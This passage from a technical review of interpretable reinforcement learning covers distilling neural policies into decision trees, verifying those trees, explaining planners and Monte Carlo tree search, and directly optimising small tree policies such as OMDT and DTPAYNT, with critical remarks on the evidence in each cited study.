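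They also proved that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics.

The second property was stability in cart-pole, meaning that the system should settle at its goal state from any nearby start. Neither the first tree nor its network was stable, even though both had perfect rewards, because the reward required only that the pole didn't fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore used a different teacher, a method from control theory, and extracted a tree with one test and a linear formula at the end of each branch. They proved this tree stable for every start within 0.03 of the goal on all four measurements of the system, again using an approximation of the physics.

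The third was robustness, which measures how far the inputs can change before the action changes. For a tree, a program can calculate the distance to the nearest region with a different action. This calculation took under three seconds for each of five states in Atari Pong. For a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

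### What a proof about the tree says about the network

A proof about the tree doesn't carry over to the network. The starting state that made the toy Pong tree fail didn't make the original network fail, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't know whether other starting states would. High fidelity doesn't solve this, because a network that matches a safe tree in 99% of states can still fail in the other 1%. To benefit from the proof, the developer has to run the tree instead of the network.

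In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that control five to seven simulated drones into decision trees with a fidelity of 97.9%. At that rate, a tree and its network would disagree on about four decisions in a run of 200 steps. The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event, and found a 0.3% chance of a collision, below their limit of 1%. They then simulated the original networks and got results within 0.6 percentage points of PRISM's.

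The real evidence about the networks comes from the simulations, which the researchers could have run without the trees. The PRISM result is also less certain than a proof usually is, because the model replaces the other drones with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. For seven drones, the collision risks of the 21 pairs add up to 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in the statistics from the recorded runs could add at most 1.68 percentage points. That would bring the total to 2.09%, more than twice the 1% limit, although they say it would stay well below 1%.

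The trees in this study each have about 1,800 tests. PRISM can process a tree that size, but a person can't realistically read one. A single decision is easier to follow because it passes through at most 15 tests. An inspector could check why a drone turned left at a particular moment, but would have to rely on the software for claims about the whole policy.

### Trees for agents that work together

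Farooq and Iqbal trained a separate tree for each drone. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *MAVIPER* why this can be a problem when agents have to coordinate. Their simpler method, IVIPER, applies VIPER to one agent at a time while the others keep using their networks. Each tree is therefore trained alongside expert networks but used alongside other trees, which make their own mistakes.

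MAVIPER trains the trees together and makes three main changes:

- All the students act together when the algorithm collects new states.
- The weight for each agent averages over what the other agents might do: wᵢ(x) = E[Qᵢ(x, aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ) − min Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]. Here x is what all the agents observe, aᵢ\* is the action that agent i's teacher would take, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The minimum is over agent i's own actions.
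- The trees grow one level at a time in turn. Before adding a level, the algorithm predicts how each finished tree will act, and discards examples where too few of the agents would choose correctly. Getting one agent's action right is of little use if its partners get theirs wrong.

Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 63 tests. When one agent used a MAVIPER tree and the rest kept their networks, the agent's team achieved at least 75% of its original performance in all three test environments.

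The benefit of joint training was clearest in a game much like Simple Adversary, where two defenders have to cover two targets. IVIPER's defenders both relied mainly on the position of the true target, while MAVIPER's usually attended to different targets. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 33% for IVIPER's.

But growing trees together is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster successor, HYDRAVIPER. It averages the Q-values of a team's agents and calculates one set of weights from them, so every tree is trained on the same critical states. CART can then fit each tree separately. HYDRAVIPER matched the performance of earlier methods in much less time, including on simulated traffic signals.

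### Long trees and single-feature tests

Decision trees often become too large to read because each test uses only one feature. In Pong, for example, the policy depends mainly on whether the ball is above the paddle. If the ball and paddle can each be at ten different heights, a tree that tests one height at a time must contain at least 18 tests to determine this exactly. A tree that can test the difference between the two heights needs only one.

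Limiting the size of the tree doesn't remove the problem. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree can perform poorly when it imitates a complex policy, because it makes poor use of its few tests. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. The trees earned about as much reward as their teachers on most tasks, but far less on the half-cheetah and on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. On LunarLander, the tree did much better than its teacher, possibly because the simpler policy generalized better. This is another reason not to judge a surrogate by its reward, since a tree that outperforms its teacher must be behaving differently.

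Another option, MoËT, uses a mixture of trees for different parts of the state space. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that one version had higher fidelity and reward than VIPER, but Milani and colleagues considered the gain too small to justify the more complicated policy.

When a teacher provides a probability for each action but no Q-values, as many neural networks do, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. This measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may differ from how much the choice matters. If the delivery robot's network were 99% sure that it should brake both on wet floors and at staircases, both situations would get the same weight, and VIPER could again produce a tree that sends the robot down the stairs.

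### INTERPRETER

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to produce trees that people could read and correct. Their method, INTERPRETER, changes the earlier procedure in four ways:

- It adds the difference between every pair of features, so that one test can compare the heights of the ball and the paddle.
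- It removes features that never change. In the submarine game Seaquest, this cuts the number of features from 172 to 54, and the number of pairs from 14,706 to 1,431.
- It limits the number of final branches, instead of the depth.
- It turns the tree into a short Python program made of if-else statements and merges redundant branches.

For Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used a tool that reads the coordinates of objects from the game's memory, so the program works from these instead of pixels. This makes the tree's tests meaningful, but the tree can't use anything missing from the list of objects. In Seaquest, for example, a policy can't respond to the submarine's oxygen level if the list doesn't include it.

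With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the teacher on the half-cheetah, but failed on Walker2D and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The programs needed difference tests on Atari, where trees without them scored far below the teachers even with many more tests.

On Pong, trees of the same size performed about equally well whether they were trained with VIPER's weights or with plain DAgger, which contradicts Bastani and colleagues' result. Kohler and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that their teacher had no reliable Q-values. The weights may therefore help much less when a developer has to derive them from probabilities.

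Short programs make some faults easy to find. The Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests, because the opponent usually follows the ball. It can fail if the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. The researchers replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, and the program then played well whether or not the opponent stopped. In Seaquest, the original game rewards the agent for shooting enemies but not for picking up divers, so the agent seldom brought divers to the surface. Adding one line raised the share of games in which it rescued at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

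These edits changed the program but not the network. They also show that a readable tree can still need careful interpretation. Kohler and colleagues say that differences between features are easy to understand because they often represent distances, but their Seaquest program also subtracts one object's vertical position from another's horizontal position, which isn't a meaningful distance.

Even a tree with perfect fidelity can misrepresent how its teacher makes decisions. In another experiment, the teacher was a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which applies set amounts on three days after sowing and depends only on the date. INTERPRETER's program made exactly the same decisions, but it combined the date with quantities that change as the crop grows. One of its tests was whether nitrogen minus plant biomass was below −930.64. The program would probably make different decisions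 from the expert's rule in a season when the crop grew unusually slowly.

Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong, and INTERPRETER's program got the highest scores for interpretability and trust. But the researchers told participants that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and didn't ask them to predict what any policy would do, so the ratings show how clear each policy looked rather than how well people understood it.

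*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils a tree with DAgger and uses a language model to turn it into a written explanation. The explanation can be wrong if either the tree or the language model is wrong. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to trees. Developers can also optimize a small tree directly for reward instead of training it to imitate a policy. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, this can work significantly better than VIPER when the tree has to be small.

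## Questioning a planner through its model and its search tree

Distillation produces a readable model for an agent that lacks one. A planner seems easier to explain, because it already works from an explicit model of its task. But understanding a planner's decision can mean reading three different things:

- the task model, which defines the available actions, when the agent can take them, what they do and what they cost;
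- the plan, which is the sequence of actions the planner chose;
- the search, in which the planner compared possible futures before choosing.

The main advantage of a model or simulator is that a program can use it to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Reading the model doesn't necessarily explain the agent's choices. The rules of chess and a list of moves are easy to read, but neither explains why a chess program preferred one move to another. Some task models aren't readable at all, such as POMCP's simulator, which can be a program of any complexity.

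### Causal links

In classical planning, the agent knows the state and the effect of every action is certain. A causal link connects an action that makes something true to a later action in the plan that needs it. Baier and colleagues note that planning researchers have widely used causal links to justify what each action contributes to a plan.

The following example adapts one from *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023). A driver has to get through a toll gate but has no cash and no weekly pass. The plan has four actions.

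| Action | What it makes true | What needs this |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the cash machine | The driver is at the machine | Withdrawing cash |
| Withdraw cash | The driver has cash | Paying the toll |
| Drive to the toll gate | The driver is at the gate | Paying the toll |
| Pay the toll | The driver is through the gate | The goal |

A program explains the trip to the cash machine by following the links between the plan's steps. The driver goes there to withdraw cash, needs the cash to pay the toll, and pays the toll to get through the gate. A link holds only if nothing in between undoes what the earlier step achieved. If the driver spent all the cash on lunch, the plan would fail at the gate because the driver couldn't pay the toll.

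An inspector can test a causal link by deleting the link's first action and simulating the rest of the plan. This plan fails without the withdrawal. But if the driver had already been carrying cash, the plan would work without the withdrawal, even though the planner could have recorded the same link. A causal link therefore shows how an action contributes to a plan, but not whether the plan needs that action. It also doesn't explain why the driver should pay cash instead of buying a pass.

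### Comparing the plan with an alternative

A contrastive explanation answers that kind of question by planning again:

1. The user names an alternative, such as buying a weekly pass.
2. A program turns it into a constraint: the plan must include buying a pass.
3. The planner solves the task again under this constraint.
4. The program compares the costs and consequences of the two plans.

Suppose the detour to the cash machine costs $2, the drive to the gate $3, the toll $5 and the pass $30, so the original plan costs $10. The cheapest plan with a pass is to buy it online and drive to the gate, which costs $33. The explanation for not buying a pass is that it would add $23.

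This answer also lets the user check the model's assumption that the driver makes only one trip. For n trips in the same week, with one visit to the cash machine, paying cash costs 2 + 8n dollars and using a pass costs 30 + 3n, so the pass is cheaper from the sixth trip onwards. A driver who commutes through the gate would learn that the plan, though correct for a single trip, solved the wrong task.

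The wording of the constraint affects whether the resulting plan answers the user's question. Suppose the user asks, "Why not drive straight to the gate?" If the constraint fixes only the first action, the planner could send the driver to the gate, back to the cash machine and then to the gate again. The user probably wanted to know what would happen at the gate without any cash.

If a planner always finds the lowest-cost plan, adding a constraint cannot lower the cost, so the difference in cost is a sound reason for the original choice. A planner that stops when time runs out may find a better plan after the constraint is added, in which case the user's question has exposed a mistake in the first plan.

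### Correcting the user's model

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the user's model of the task differs from the planner's. Model reconciliation is a search for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make the planner's plan the best one.

Suppose the user believes that the toll gate accepts cards and that a weekly pass costs $20. In the user's model, the driver could go straight to the gate and pay $8 by card, so the $10 plan looks wasteful. A program can try the corrections one at a time. Correcting the price of the pass doesn't help, because paying by card still looks cheapest. Correcting the belief about cards leaves a choice between $10 with cash and $23 with a pass, which makes the planner's plan look right, so the program explains the plan by telling the user that the gate doesn't accept cards.

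If the user had believed that a pass cost $4, the program would have had to correct both beliefs, because a plan with a pass would have cost only $7.

A minimal explanation is short, but it can leave the user with false beliefs that matter later. In the first case, the user still thinks a pass costs $20 and might buy one for four trips when paying cash would be cheaper.

The method also assumes that the planner's model is right. If the gate has recently started to accept cards, correcting the user replaces a true belief with a false one. *Explainable Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) criticises research on classical planning for generally assuming that the agent's plan is optimal, which reduces explanation to correcting the user. It argues that information should flow both ways, since a human supervisor may know things that a robot does not. A disagreement between the models is therefore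 a reason to check both.

It is also hard to find out what the user believes. In *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020), Baier and Kaisers point out that a question such as "Why this move and not that one?" reveals little about the user's thinking, because countless imperfect models could lead someone to ask it. According to Baier and colleagues, researchers have also done very little to adapt model reconciliation to reinforcement learning agents.

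### What a search tree contains

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the family of algorithms that includes POMCP, produces a tree of simulated futures. For each action the search tried, the tree stores a visit count, an average value and the outcomes of the simulations. These data determined the planner's choice, so they seem to be the right information for explaining it.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. At one point the agent chose to go left after simulating that move 363 times.

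| Action | Average value | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.733 | 58.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% |
| Down | −0.789 | 78.4% |

Left has the highest average, but it leads right by only 0.028. If every simulation had scored either −1 or 0, the standard error of left's average would be about 0.023, not counting the uncertainty in right's average. The agent may well have preferred left by chance.

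Visit counts are ambiguous too. MCTS runs most of its simulations on actions that look promising, so a low count may mean that an action is bad or that its first few simulations happened to return low values. An action's average value combines the effect of the action with everything that happened later in the simulations, including moves that the planner picked at random.

MCTS can also choose differently from one run to the next with the same model, so Baier and Kaisers conclude that an explanation based on the model alone can't fully account for the planner's decisions.

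One proposal is to make the search tree readable in two stages. A program first selects the few branches that bear on the question, such as the recommended move and the user's alternative. It then summarises the simulations below each branch in terms of events that matter to the user. If an opponent captured a key piece in 12% of the simulations after one move and in 45% after another, the user has a reason to prefer the first move. This resembles reward decomposition, but uses events instead of sources of reward.

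Baier and Kaisers built such a tool for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. Users can ask why the program didn't recommend a particular move, explore any branch of the tree, or tell the program to search a neglected move for longer. They can also specify the opponent's reply to a move and have the program search again assuming that reply. The researchers did not test whether these explanations helped anyone. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) identifies only a handful of approaches to explaining MCTS.

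### Checking formulas on the tree

Some questions about a tree have exact answers. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, translate questions into computation tree logic (CTL), a language for statements about branching futures. It combines two kinds of operator:

- A means "on every branch", and E means "on at least one branch".
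- G means "at every point from now on", and F means "at some point".

AG(on time) means the passenger is on time at every point on every branch, and EF(late) means the passenger is late at some point on at least one branch.

The planner assigns passengers to vehicles in a public transport service where people book trips individually. A dispatcher might ask whether a passenger will arrive too late. The program fills in a question template, turns it into a formula, checks the formula at each node of the search tree, and puts the results into a text template. According to the resulting text in one example, the planner simulated about 150 scenarios, and the passenger was late about 10% of the time, by 19 to 27 minutes, averaging 23.

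When a user asks about another vehicle, the program first checks whether assigning that vehicle would break a hard constraint, such as its capacity. If not, the program checks whether the assignment would make passengers late. If the planner has barely explored the alternative, the program extends the search from that point.

The choice of formula needs care. An and colleagues translate almost the same question about lateness as AG(late) in one place and as AG(on time) in another. Both formulas are false if the passenger is late on 10% of the branches, because the passenger is then neither always late nor always on time. The percentage is more informative than either result.

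The percentage can also be misleading, because the program appears to calculate it from the nodes of the tree rather than the probabilities of different futures. Suppose two futures are equally likely and the passenger is late in only one. If the search expanded 10 nodes in the late future and 90 in the other, 10% of the nodes would show a delay, although the real risk is 50%.

A formula can also hold in the search tree but not in the actual task, because the tree contains only a sample of possible futures. As with a set of traces that shows no failures, if none of 150 independent scenarios contains a delay, the risk of one is probably below about 2%, but it may not be zero.

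An and colleagues tested their explanations in a survey of 82 people, about 40% of whom knew nothing about MCTS. Participants looked at five routing decisions and rated three kinds of explanation: the program's text, a map, and a drawing of the search tree. They rated the text highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. Their understanding of the tree drawing didn't noticeably improve with practice, which suggests that the raw tree is of little use to most people.

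However, the survey compared text with pictures, so it can't show how much the logic contributed. It also measured what people thought of the explanations and did not test whether they could predict the planner's choices or spot bad ones.

The survey gives only weak evidence about which questions the program answers best. An and colleagues write that answers to contrastive questions had the most sufficient detail. Averaged across their five scenarios, these answers did score highest, at 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.23 for factual questions and 4.18 for questions that needed more search. But in their overall figures, contrastive questions scored lowest, at 4.28, compared with 4.33 and 4.35 for the other two types.

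### Asking questions in ordinary language

Templates limit what people can ask. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users type any question. A language model assigns each question about a decision to one of 26 types and writes the corresponding formula. Ordinary code then evaluates the formula on the search tree, and a language model turns the result into an answer. For general questions about the planner or the transport service, the system retrieves passages from a short collection of background documents.

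The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and asked each one three times. They scored the answers with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. With the language model Llama 3.1, the system scored 68%, compared with 26% for Llama on its own. With a GPT-4 model, it scored 72%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o on its own.

The improvement is large, but the test doesn't show how much of it comes from the logic and how much from the numbers that the system calculated from the tree and gave its language model. A fairer comparison would give the same numbers to the model without the logic. Even with the logic, more than a quarter of the answers failed the check. A later version, *LogiEx* (2026), also runs new searches for "what if" questions. It reports almost the same improvements, so these may come from the same experiment.

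Lu and colleagues tried to avoid formulas because experts have to rewrite the query types and scoring functions for each new task. In their system, a language model identifies the state and action in the question. Rules, with some human involvement, determine whether the search tree holds enough evidence, and the planner runs more simulations if it doesn't. The language model then writes an answer from the statistics in the tree.

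The evaluation used 21 handwritten questions about FrozenLake. The language model identified the right state in 20 cases but the right action in only 15. The rules for deciding whether the tree had enough evidence gave the correct result in all 21 cases. The evaluation also checked whether the answers mentioned the key evidence, but the paper's text and table give different counts for some of these checks.

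One of the printed answers shows why formulas may be worth the extra effort. It explains the decision to go left in FrozenLake by giving the risk of going down as 34.1%, but a few lines later it gives that same risk as 78.4%. It also calls the risk of going left "relatively lower", although the risks of left and right differ by only 1.6 percentage points, and it never mentions going up. Anyone using a language model to explain a search tree should print the original statistics next to the answer.

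### When the tree lacks the answer

Mazzi and colleagues object that an online planner may lack the information needed for a contrastive answer. When a user asks about an alternative, POMCP may have tried it only a few times. Baier and Kaisers describe a similar problem in chess. A student might ask why a program recommends a timid move when it could capture the queen. The program may have hardly explored the capture, because its chess knowledge immediately showed that the exchange would go badly.

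In the Tiger problem, for example, suppose the agent has one action left and has heard one growl. Opening the door more likely to be safe would then earn 5.5 less reward on average than listening. If POMCP simulated opening that door only 60 times, the standard error of its estimate would be about 5, so the tree would contain only weak evidence that opening the door is worse.

Another 2,000 simulations of opening the door would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 and settle the question. An and colleagues, Baier and Kaisers, and Lu and colleagues all extend the search in this way. The objection is therefore correct about what the planner has stored, but the planner can often obtain the missing information later. An inspector needs the simulator and the agent's belief at the time of the decision to run the extra simulations, so a log alone isn't enough.

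The new simulations show whether opening the door would have been worse, but not what the planner had found when it decided to listen. If its 60 attempts had been unusually lucky, their average might have been better than the −1 for listening, and the planner might have opened the door. An inspector investigating a past decision should therefore save the original tree and report its estimates separately from any later ones. Baier and Kaisers caution that even if a longer search favours the user's alternative, the original choice may have been reasonable in the time available.

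### Formal explanations of neural policies

A neural policy produces no search tree, but a model of the task can still help to explain it. Selvey and colleagues explain a policy's whole sequence of actions with a set of facts about the starting state. The policy must produce the same sequence from every state in which those facts hold. An explanation is minimal if removing any fact would make this condition fail.

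Their algorithm starts with every fact about the initial state and tries to remove them one at a time:

1. Remove a fact, so that it could take any value.
2. Use a solver to check whether the policy could now choose a different first action.
3. If not, update the remaining facts to include the effects of that action, and check the next one.
4. Stop when an action overwrites the removed fact, because its original value no longer matters.
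5. If the solver finds a different action at any step, put the fact back.

Suppose the driver in the toll gate example heads for the destination if they have cash or a pass. Otherwise, they go to the cash machine, then withdraw cash if it is sunny or buy a pass online if it isn't. On a sunny Friday, the algorithm can remove "Friday" because the day doesn't affect any action. It can't remove "sunny", because on a rainy day the driver would buy a pass. The sequence of actions alone looks sensible, but the explanation shows that the policy depends on the weather, which a developer would probably consider a flaw.

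This guarantee is much stronger than the fidelity of a decision tree because it covers every state that matches the explanation, though it covers no other states. There may also be several minimal explanations. If a driver has both cash and a pass, either one would explain driving straight to the gate, and the one the algorithm reports depends on the order in which it removes facts.

Selvey and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained for four standard planning problems. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between two rooms, most explanations contained about a quarter of the network's input facts. The algorithm was 5 to 10 times faster than a simpler version that checked the whole sequence at once. However, the problems were small, including sliding puzzles on a 2 × 2 grid and parking problems with two cars. In Gripper, the algorithm explained plans of up to 41 actions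 for 14 balls but didn't finish the 15-ball problem within the four-hour limit.

The researchers had to use sparse networks, with most connections removed, because standard ones were too large for the solver. The method also assumes that the effect of every action is certain, so it doesn't apply directly to Tiger or to the robot tasks in the XPOMCP experiments.

### Adding a symbolic model afterwards

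Selvey and colleagues' method requires a symbolic model, which describes the task in terms that people understand, but many agents don't have one. *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable* (Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) proposes learning such a model from the agent after it has been built. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard language for describing actions by their conditions and effects.

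In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent whose only input is pixels jumps over a skull on its way to a key, and a user asks why it didn't walk straight through. Highlighting pixels wouldn't explain the danger. A symbolic model could show that the character can move left only if it has a sword or isn't next to the skull.

To build such a model, a program needs the user to give examples of states in which each concept, such as "next to the skull", is true or false. It trains a classifier to recognise each concept, then samples experiences from the agent's simulator or internal model to learn which conditions the actions need. It doesn't have to learn the whole game. On the first screen, for example, the character can't get a sword, so the condition reduces to not being next to the skull. If the program can't explain a decision with the concepts it has, it asks the user for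 more.

This lets the agent keep whatever representation works best instead of forcing it to use human concepts. But the explanation can be wrong if a classifier misidentifies the skull or the sample leaves out important situations. Sreedharan and Kambhampati recommend estimating the model's uncertainty and telling the user about it. They argue for the approach but report no experiments.

They also distinguish between explaining why a decision is better than an alternative and explaining how the agent reached it, and consider their approach better suited to the first. The explanation about the skull describes the game, so an agent that had never learned to avoid skulls and jumped at that spot out of habit would get the same explanation. To find out whether the skull influenced this agent, an inspector would have to remove the skull and see whether the agent still jumps.

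## Building a policy that can be read from the start

If an agent runs a readable policy itself, nobody has to measure the policy's fidelity. The hard part is finding a good policy that is short enough to read. As an optimisation problem, the task is to

maximise V(π) over all policies π of the chosen form

where V(π) is the total reward that π earns on average. The form might be a decision tree with at most three tests on any branch, or a controller with at most five memory nodes.

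### What a size limit costs

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* illustrates the trade-off between tree size and performance with a maze in which a robot has a 10% chance of slipping into an unintended cell at each step. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but representing it requires a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2, which has at most three tests, takes 13.3 steps on average.

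In one cell, the smaller tree steers the robot into a wall, so the robot usually stays in place until it happens to slip into the cell above. The tree does this because its size limit leaves no test to treat that cell separately. Odd actions in a small policy may therefore come from the size limit, and an inspector might mistake them for errors in the model or the training.

A task can also have several optimal policies, some much easier to write down than others. In one experiment, a standard solver computed an optimal policy that no tree of depth 5 could represent, although a tree of depth 2 could represent an equally good one. A developer who solves the task first and then builds a tree to copy the solution may end up with a far larger tree than the task requires.

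### The best tree of a fixed depth

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the best tree directly. Their method, OMDT, writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, and in which some variables must be whole numbers. It builds on a standard way of solving an MDP:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

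Here r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) is the number of times the agent can expect to do so. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step. The values of x must balance in every state:

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s′, a, s) x(s′, a)

The sum on the left is over actions, and the sum on the right is over earlier states s′ and actions. The agent must leave a state as often as it enters it, either by starting there, with probability p₀(s), or by arriving from an earlier state.

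On its own, this program finds the best policy, however large it is. Vos and Verwer add four sets of binary variables that describe a tree.

| Variable | Meaning when it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| b(m, j, k) | Node m tests whether feature j is above threshold k |
| d(s, m) | State s goes right at node m |
| c(t, a) | Leaf t, the end of a branch, chooses action a |
| π(s, a) | The policy takes action a in state s |

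The constraints give each node one test, each leaf one action and each state one action. They also make every state go left or right according to the test. To make the policy obey the tree, OMDT adds a constraint for every combination of state, leaf and action. For a tree of depth 3, it is

(number of tests that send s towards leaf t) + c(t, a) − 3 ≤ π(s, a)

If all three tests on the path to leaf t send s towards it, and the leaf's action is a, the left side is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, so the policy has to take a. Otherwise the left side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect.

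The final constraint, x(s, a) ≤ 100 π(s, a), stops the agent from taking any action that the tree doesn't choose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of x over all states and actions add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so no single value can be higher than 100.

While the solver runs, it keeps the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward that any tree of that depth could earn. When the best tree's reward equals that limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that depth is better. VIPER, the distillation method, can't prove this even when it finds the best tree.

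Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 tasks, with trees of depth 3 and a two-hour limit. VIPER imitated an optimal policy. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time to prove OMDT's tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| FrozenLake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | Not proved |
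| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | Not proved |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | Not proved |

OMDT's trees came close to the unrestricted optimum on eight of the 13 tasks. On one of these, a 3D navigation task, an exact copy of the optimal policy needed 68 tests, while OMDT's tree did equally well with seven. Vos and Verwer count 11 wins over VIPER, but three of those are ties at the maximum score.

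The 12 × 12 FrozenLake result shows why imitation can fail even with a perfect teacher. The teacher often crossed the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But the small tree couldn't follow the rest of the teacher's route and never reached that side. It stayed on the left, where its remaining leaves were too few to avoid the holes. OMDT gains nothing from leaves in places its own policy never visits, so it used its leaves on the left.

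In XOR, the right action depends on two features together, and testing either one alone gives almost no information about which action to take. Algorithms such as CART choose one test at a time, so they can't reliably pick a useful first test. OMDT avoids this problem by choosing all the tests together.

### How quickly the search grows

The number of possible trees limits this approach. In 4 × 4 FrozenLake, a test can compare either coordinate with one of three values, so there are six possible tests. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, and the agent has four actions, which gives

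6⁷ × 4⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ trees

On the 12 × 12 grid, there are 22 possible tests and about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ trees. One more level would raise the number of trees to about 6 × 10²⁹. A solver can rule out most trees without trying them, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem. OMDT proved its tree optimal on only seven of the 13 tasks. On noughts and crosses, which needed 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, it did worse than VIPER after two hours.

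OMDT also needs the probability of every transition. VIPER can work with a simulator, which is often all a developer has.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* introduces a faster exact method, DTPAYNT, which rules out large groups of trees together:

1. Start with the group of all trees of a given shape.
2. For each state, find the actions that at least one tree in the group could take there. Compute the best policy that uses only those actions, whether or not a single tree could represent it.
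3. Discard the whole group if this policy is no better than the best tree so far, because no tree in the group can beat it.
4. Otherwise, ask the solver Z3 whether some tree in the group represents the policy exactly. If so, save that tree and move on to the next group.
5. If not, find a few states whose actions no single tree can combine. Use them to choose a threshold, feature or action on which to split the group in two, and repeat from step 2.

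If the best policy for the maze doesn't fit into a tree of depth 2, the algorithm could separately consider the trees that send the agent up from the starting cell and those that send it right. Step 2 is fast because solving an ordinary MDP is much easier than finding the best small tree, which is NP-hard.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* compares DTPAYNT with OMDT on 21 models at depths up to 8, with 20 minutes per run, and reports that DTPAYNT was orders of magnitude faster. For a model of a consensus protocol, in which computers have to agree on a value, DTPAYNT found a tree with ten tests that achieved 93% of optimal performance. A tool that copies a computed policy produced a tree about 38 times larger.

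DTPAYNT can also shrink a tree made by another tool. On a model with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. This makes very large models tractable, but only if a small tree with good performance exists. When time runs out, the developer gets the best tree found so far, without a proof that it is the best possible.

If a leaf in one of these trees names an action that isn't available in the current state, the agent picks an available action at random. This keeps the tree small, because it doesn't need to test which actions are possible, but a reader can't tell from the tree alone where the agent will act randomly.

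### Training a tree like a neural network

Reinforcement learning usually trains neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numbers in whatever direction improves the result. This doesn't work directly on a decision tree, because moving a threshold from 0.40 to 0.41 usually changes no decisions and so gives the algorithm no information about which direction is better.

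Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by making the tests soft. Each node combines all the features x in a weighted sum and sends the decision partly down both branches. The share that goes down the "yes" branch is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

where β holds the weights, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. Small changes to any of these numbers now change the result slightly, so gradient descent works.

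The soft tree is difficult to read because every node uses every feature and every leaf affects every action. After training, Silva and colleagues therefore convert it into a hard tree, in which each node keeps only the feature with the largest weight and each leaf keeps only its most likely action.

Suppose a node has weights of 0.6 for height and 0.5 for speed, a threshold of 1 and a sharpness of 5. If height and speed are both 1.5, the weighted sum is 1.65 and 96% of the decision goes down the "yes" branch. The hard version keeps only height and divides the threshold by its weight, so the test becomes "is height above 1.67?" A height of 1.5 now leads to "no", and the agent may do the opposite of what it learned.

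Errors like this can ruin a policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the average reward fell from 97.9 for the soft tree to −88 for the hard one. In cart-pole, it fell only from 500 to 499.5. The hard trees still did much better than trees that Silva and colleagues fitted to recorded decisions, which scored −280.9 and 66.3 on the same tasks.

The training method matters too. Silva and colleagues studied a chain of four states in which the threshold should be 2.5. With Q-learning, which trains the tree to estimate the value of each action, the threshold could stop moving at five points, only one of which was correct. With policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, it could stop only at about 2.47. This is a very small example, but it supports their decision to use policy gradients.

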